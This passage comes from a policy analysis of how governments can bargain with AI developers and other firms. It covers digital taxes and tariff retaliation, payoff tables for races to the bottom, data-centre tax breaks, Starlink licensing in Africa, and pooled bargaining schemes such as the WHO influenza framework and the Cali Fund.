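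However, dropping digital taxes has not reliably protected countries from tariffs. Canada and India dropped theirs and then faced higher tariffs. The November proposals also bear little relation to digital policy. India, which abolished its levies, faces a higher rate than the European Union, where several members still charge theirs, and Britain is not among the 14 economies. The proposals concern manufacturing, and the EU's rate reflects a wider deal, so they don't show that digital taxes are safe from retaliation, but they suggest that a country may give up a tax and get little in return.

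The countries that held out have some advantages. Britain and France are rich, and Britain buys about as many goods from the United States as it sells there, which gives American officials less reason to single it out. Their taxes also began before the current round of tariffs. The closest recent example is Australia, which passed its news charge in August 2026 despite American objections, but it is too early to know what the consequences will be. Few poorer countries have held out.

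Malaysia kept some of its conditions. It refused to drop its rules on ownership by Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous majority, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. It also kept its service tax, though American negotiators won the removal of a specific charge on American platforms. A small country may therefore be able to defend a few conditions that matter to it if it gives way on others.

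Retaliation is a much weaker argument against training requirements in public contracts. Neither agreement forbids them, and no country is known to have faced American tariffs for asking an AI supplier to train its civil servants. Such training also serves the American goal of selling more AI abroad, though American officials would have less reason to welcome a requirement that it cover several companies' models.

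## Whether countries undercut or support one another

A government that sets a condition on market access may lose a developer to a country that asks for nothing. When countries weaken their terms one after another for fear of losing a firm to a rival, economists call it a race to the bottom. The risk is much greater when a developer is choosing where to build than when it is choosing where to sell.

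### One site or two markets

Suppose a developer needs one data centre to serve two neighbouring countries, A and B. Hosting it is worth $10 million a year to either country. Each government may also require free computing time for its universities, worth another $6 million a year. If both set the same terms, the developer is equally likely to pick either, so each country expects half the gain. If only one requires the computing time, the developer builds in the other. The table shows each country's expected gain in millions of dollars a year, with A's first.

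| | B requires computing time | B drops the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires computing time** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A drops the requirement** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Country A does better by dropping the requirement whatever country B does. If B keeps it, A expects $10 million instead of $8 million, and if B drops it, A expects $5 million instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both drop the requirement and expect $5 million each, although they would have expected $8 million each if both had kept it.

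Even once neither country asks for anything, A could offer a $1 million tax break, win the data centre for certain and be left with $9 million. B could then offer more, and the bidding might continue until the tax breaks had used up nearly all of the $10 million.

The result changes if the condition is worth more than the building. If the computing time were worth $14 million, each country would expect $12 million when both required it, compared with a certain $10 million if it alone dropped the requirement. Each would then do better to keep the requirement, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Data centres employ few people, so the computing time may be worth more than the building, but the result also depends on the developer having no cheaper third country to go to.

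Selling is different. Suppose the developer earns $20 million a year in each country, each country gains $12 million from using the model, and each government asks for training worth $4 million.

| | B requires training | B drops the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires training** | 16, 16 | 16, 12 |
| **A drops the requirement** | 12, 16 | 12, 12 |

A now gains $4 million by keeping its condition, whatever B does. The developer cannot replace A's customers by selling to B's, so it would rather earn $16 million in A than nothing.

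This argument assumes the developer can serve both countries. If it had enough computing power for only one, it would choose the country without a condition, and the race to the bottom would return. Anthropic has warned investors that computing power limits its sales, which suggests this could happen, at least for the newest models.

B's choice can also weaken or strengthen A's bargaining position. If the developer leaves A during a dispute, A's companies may lose orders to competitors in B that still have the model, so A has more to lose from a failed deal. But if B has promised never to set conditions, the developer has less reason to fear that conceding to A will lead B to demand the same, so it may concede more easily.

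### Tax competition and data centres

Research on taxes fits the first game. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When the other countries cut their headline corporate tax rates by an average of one percentage point, a country typically cut its own by about 0.7 points. The effect appeared only among countries that let capital move freely across their borders.

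Tax breaks for individual projects usually matter less than politicians claim. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that they decide where a firm invests in only 2% to 25% of cases. Data centres seem to be an exception. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that about 90% of the data-centre investment that had received the state's tax exemption would not have come without it. Operators can put a data centre almost anywhere with enough power and fast connections, and they pay any sales tax on servers again each time they replace the equipment.

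Around 38 to 40 US states now offer tax exemptions for data centers, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. When Texas created its exemption 13 years ago, lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million in a two-year budget. The state now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028–29, as Gainey (2026) reported in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* the state. The annual cost stayed between $5 million and $30 million until 2022 and reached at least $1.3 billion in 2026, according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*.

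Texas law requires each qualifying data centre to create at least 20 jobs. If all 138 qualifying centres created only 20, the state would be giving up about $470,000 a year for each job. Most centres probably employ more people, but the tax exemption has no upper limit and grows with the cost of the equipment. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, calculated in 2016 that 11 large US data-centre deals had cost an average of $1.95 million per job.

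Texas has also done little to check that companies meet their commitments. By July 2026 it had audited only 20 of the 138 centres and found six of those 20 out of compliance (Cobler 2026, *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*).

In 2026 the race to offer data centres tax breaks partly reversed. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June to repeal its tax breaks (Corbley 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Virginia introduced the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use but kept its billion-dollar exemption (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Washington State's governor wants to end its last exemption for new data centres, and Texas lawmakers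 are considering limits or repeal.

These states did not need an agreement with one another to change course. *States consider ending data center tax breaks* (Sowers, 2026) links the changes to a public backlash, which has made hosting a data centre less attractive to politicians. Companies are also short of sites with enough electricity, so a state that can supply it can ask for more. Losing the exemptions could raise the cost of a project by more than 7%, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). It is too early to tell whether companies will move to states that kept theirs.

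Countries compete in the same way. India offers a 20-year tax exemption, while Thailand and Brazil give tax breaks in return for training or reserved capacity. Competition has not removed those conditions, but each government gives up tax revenue to secure them.

### Starlink and South Africa's neighbours

Starlink is a test of the second game, because it needs a licence in each country but does not have to choose between them. It started in Nigeria and Rwanda in 2023 and had reached 27 African countries by June 2026, according to Mzekandaba.

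Some governments gave up local-ownership terms. Kenya dropped a rule requiring 30% local ownership of technology and telecoms firms in 2023, the year Starlink launched there. Lesotho licensed Starlink in April 2025 despite objections that it had no local shareholders. According to a US diplomatic cable reported by the Washington Post, Lesotho's government hoped the licence would show goodwill in trade talks with the United States, which had threatened it with a 50% tariff.

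Uganda held out for different terms. Starlink's service there shut down completely on 1 January 2026. The licence that followed focuses on ensuring the state can collect revenue and hold the company accountable for data, according to Mzekandaba.

Namibia's regulator rejected Starlink's licence application in March 2026 and upheld the decision in June (Xinhua, *Namibia regulator upholds rejection of Starlink licence bid*, 2026). Starlink's local company was wholly foreign-owned and had no exemption from a rule requiring 51% Namibian ownership. The regulator also cited national security and Starlink's compliance history, so it might have refused even without the ownership rule. It received 624 requests to reconsider and a petition with more than 5,000 signatures, but rejected nearly all the requests on procedural grounds and referred the objectors to the High Court (Kariko, *Cran slams door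 on Starlink bid*, 2026). Starlink sent its own request more than six weeks after the deadline, which suggests that Namibia was not an urgent market for it.

Other countries' licences for Starlink have not visibly weakened South Africa's position. In August 2026, long after entering most of the neighbouring countries, Starlink's owner SpaceX was still lobbying South Africa's regulator and still offering to connect schools and build infrastructure. It cannot reach South African customers without a South African licence, apart from some people who use equipment registered across the border.

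The neighbours' decisions may still have affected South African politics, since South Africans can see a service next door that they cannot buy. Those decisions also removed the chance of a joint demand. If the whole region had insisted on local ownership stakes, SpaceX would have had to choose between its policy of not selling equity and access to all those markets. It might still have refused, because Africa provides only about one in twenty of its users.

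### When countries copy one another

Conditions can spread between countries as well as disappear. Australia's 2021 news code inspired Canada's 2023 law, and Australia then designed its new charge so that platforms could not avoid it by removing news, as Meta had done in Canada. Digital services taxes spread faster. Within two years of France's 2019 tax, Austria, Britain, Italy, Spain and Turkey had similar ones.

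These countries may have been safer because there were several of them. In June 2021 the United States announced tariffs on goods from five of them and India, then immediately suspended the tariffs while governments negotiated a global tax deal. In 2025, when Canada was about to collect its tax for the first time, it faced the US threat alone and gave way. But the US administration had also changed by then, and the new one had a very different attitude to tariffs.

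Because of precedent cost, a firm will resist the first country most strongly. A country that joins later asks for something the firm already pays elsewhere. Governments could avoid the disadvantage of going first by acting together. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 million of local sales would accept a levy of at most 13% if it expected the levy to spread to 5% of its other sales. If five such countries introduced the levy on the same day, the developer would lose $100 million a year in profit by leaving all five. It would then accept a levy of up to 29%, again assuming that the levy spreads to 5% of its remaining sales.

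A group of countries gains by reducing precedent cost and by stopping its members from undercutting one another. It can also share the cost of a fallback that no member could afford alone. The group's size does not help by itself. Five identical countries bargaining together would have five times as much to offer and to lose as one country, so the simple bargaining formula would give each of them the same transfer it would get alone.

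A government could pass a law under which a condition takes effect only once countries with a certain share of the market have adopted the same one. No government would then have to go first, though a large country could delay everyone by not adopting the condition.

### What pooled bargaining has achieved

Countries have already tried to bargain together for a share of the benefits from viruses and genetic data, with widely varying results. In these schemes, they withhold something companies need for research rather than access to customers.

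**The influenza framework** grew out of Indonesia's decision to stop sharing avian influenza samples, which it feared companies would turn into vaccines it could not afford. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries send samples of dangerous influenza viruses to a network of laboratories. A company that wants them signs a binding contract with WHO, and vaccine makers typically promise to donate at least 10% of their output during a pandemic or reserve it at affordable prices, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*.

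Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO each year. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* explains that the payments depend on a company's sales of seasonal influenza vaccine. It adds that most companies pay although they don't have to, but some are frustrated that they have little influence over how WHO spends the money. By its fifteenth year the scheme had collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines or whether their home governments would allow the exports.

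The pool's main weakness is that it controls only physical samples. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that genetic sequence data fall outside the framework's definition of biological materials and do not pass through the same contracts. A company can therefore design a vaccine from a published sequence without asking for the virus. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has bargained as strongly for poorer countries as those countries expected.

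**The Cali Fund** cannot withhold anything from companies that don't pay. Countries created it at the 2024 biodiversity summit to collect money from companies that use genetic data from nature, such as makers of medicines and cosmetics. It suggests a payment of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and its designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three small companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At the suggested revenue rate, a single company with revenue of $50 billion would contribute $50 million, about 7,000 times as much.

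Anyone can download the data from public databases, and payment is voluntary. Pakhi Das of the non-profit Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed a law to encourage contributions or was discussing one. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, said that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. According to documents examined by Sherrington and Healy (*How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, 2026), the drug industry's international federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. At the October 2026 summit, the president's draft decision kept the suggested rates and sent the unresolved questions to a working group (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*).

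**The pandemic agreement** would extend the influenza model to other dangerous diseases. It sets a target of giving WHO 20% of real-time production during a pandemic emergency (Shao 2026, *Beyond frictionless access*). WHO's members adopted the agreement in May 2025 without an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and they cannot implement it until they agree on one. They now hope to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

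Countries disagree over what they may withhold. African governments want to keep samples and data in national or regional centres and release them only to manufacturers that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Many other developing countries also want binding contracts, but the European Union, home to several large drugmakers, opposes them (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Withholding data could also slow the response to an outbreak, including in the countries that withhold it.

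| Pool | What it can withhold | What it asks for | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Physical virus samples | Yearly payments and at least 10% of pandemic vaccines | $350 million collected, about 11% of production pledged |
| Cali Fund | Nothing | 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue | $7,085 collected |
| Pandemic agreement | Samples and data, if members agree to hold them back | 20% of production | No annex |

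The three cases suggest that a pool needs to control something companies cannot easily get elsewhere. Three cases are too few to prove this, and the influenza framework also benefits from having a small number of companies that deal with WHO every year. AI customers meet this condition better than genetic data do, because a company can copy a genetic sequence from a public database but has to reach a customer such as a bank or ministry in the customer's own country.

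### Who could bargain together over AI

The table extends the earlier estimates, for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, to three possible groups.

| Group | Rough share of revenue | Highest rate if 5% of other sales follow | Highest rate if 25% follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10% | 28% | 12% |
| Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| African Union | 1.5% | 9% | 2% |

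The African Union would gain the most from pooling. South Africa alone could get at most about $1.5 million a year if 5% of other sales followed, while the whole continent could get up to $70 million. That is still only about five cents per person and, like the earlier figures for poorer countries, is probably an overestimate.

The **European Union** is the only one of these groups that can already make binding rules for a single market. It also bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly for its members. A common tax would need all 27 governments to agree, so a condition on public contracts or on sales would be easier to adopt. The EU sides with sellers in the pandemic talks, but it may see binding contracts differently in AI, where most of its members are buyers.

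The **African Union** arranged a joint order of 220 million vaccine doses from Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and African countries negotiate as a group in the pandemic talks. The continent's free-trade area has rules on digital trade, but it has no body that can license an AI developer or shut one out, so national governments would have to enforce every condition. A joint tender for schools or hospitals would need fewer new powers, since each government could refuse to buy outside it.

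The mid-sized economies have enough money to improve their fallback. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes that they share the cost of training their own models. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, and each country could then run it for its own people. By the essay's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and Europe has only 5%.

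The model would not have to match the best American ones to be useful. Suppose a shared model costs $500 million a year and would leave each of five countries $200 million a year better off if an American developer withdrew. Under the equal-split formula, each country could then get $100 million a year more from the developer. Together the five would recover the cost even if nobody used the model, while one country paying for it alone would lose $400 million a year.

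Some of these countries also supply things that AI developers need. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests that small groups of countries could use their control of parts of the supply chain to bargain, such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The paper is a research agenda and gives no example of a group winning a concession this way. As a caution, Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

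### Why groups break up

Members want different things. A poor country may want free licences for teachers, while Japan may want access to the newest models for its companies. A shared demand for money avoids this problem, because each government can spend its part as it likes. But a levy is the demand most likely to provoke American tariffs.

Some governments also gain from staying uncommitted. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that South Korea, Singapore and India delay their choices and align selectively with the United States or China. They would lose some of that freedom if they joined a bloc that confronts American developers.

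A developer can exploit these differences by offering one member a better deal. Suppose five countries expect $6 million each from a joint deal, or $30 million in total. If one leaves, the other four can get only $4 million each, or $16 million in total. The developer could then pay the country that leaves up to $14 million without being worse off. An offer of $9 million would give that country 50% more than its share of the joint deal and save the developer $5 million.

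The group could protect itself by requiring that better terms for one member apply to all. The extra $3 million for one country would then cost the developer $15 million. Standard contracts, like those of the influenza framework, have a similar effect. But a developer that can't make exceptions will bargain harder over the common terms.

The United States can also split a group by making agreements with individual members. Since late 2025 it has signed health agreements with a number of African countries and sought access to pathogen samples alongside its aid, while those countries' diplomats argue in Geneva for a common system. Its trade agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia, if they take effect, would limit what the two countries can promise a Southeast Asian group on digital taxes and technology transfer.

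Even a very large group of countries can give way under pressure. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinational companies. In June 2025, after the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the minimum tax.

Chinese open-weight models help a group of countries bargain with American developers, because they give every member something to use if talks fail. But China can also weaken the group by offering individual members a data centre or cheap computing power, since a member that accepted might see little reason to hold out for the group's terms. American officials might also treat a group that relied on Chinese models as hostile.

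Countries that cannot agree on common terms could still tell one another what developers have offered them. A government that knows its neighbour got 2,000 free licences is less likely to accept 500, or to drop a condition because a developer says nobody else has asked for it. If governments share this information in confidence, developers have less reason to fear that each concession will become a public precedent.
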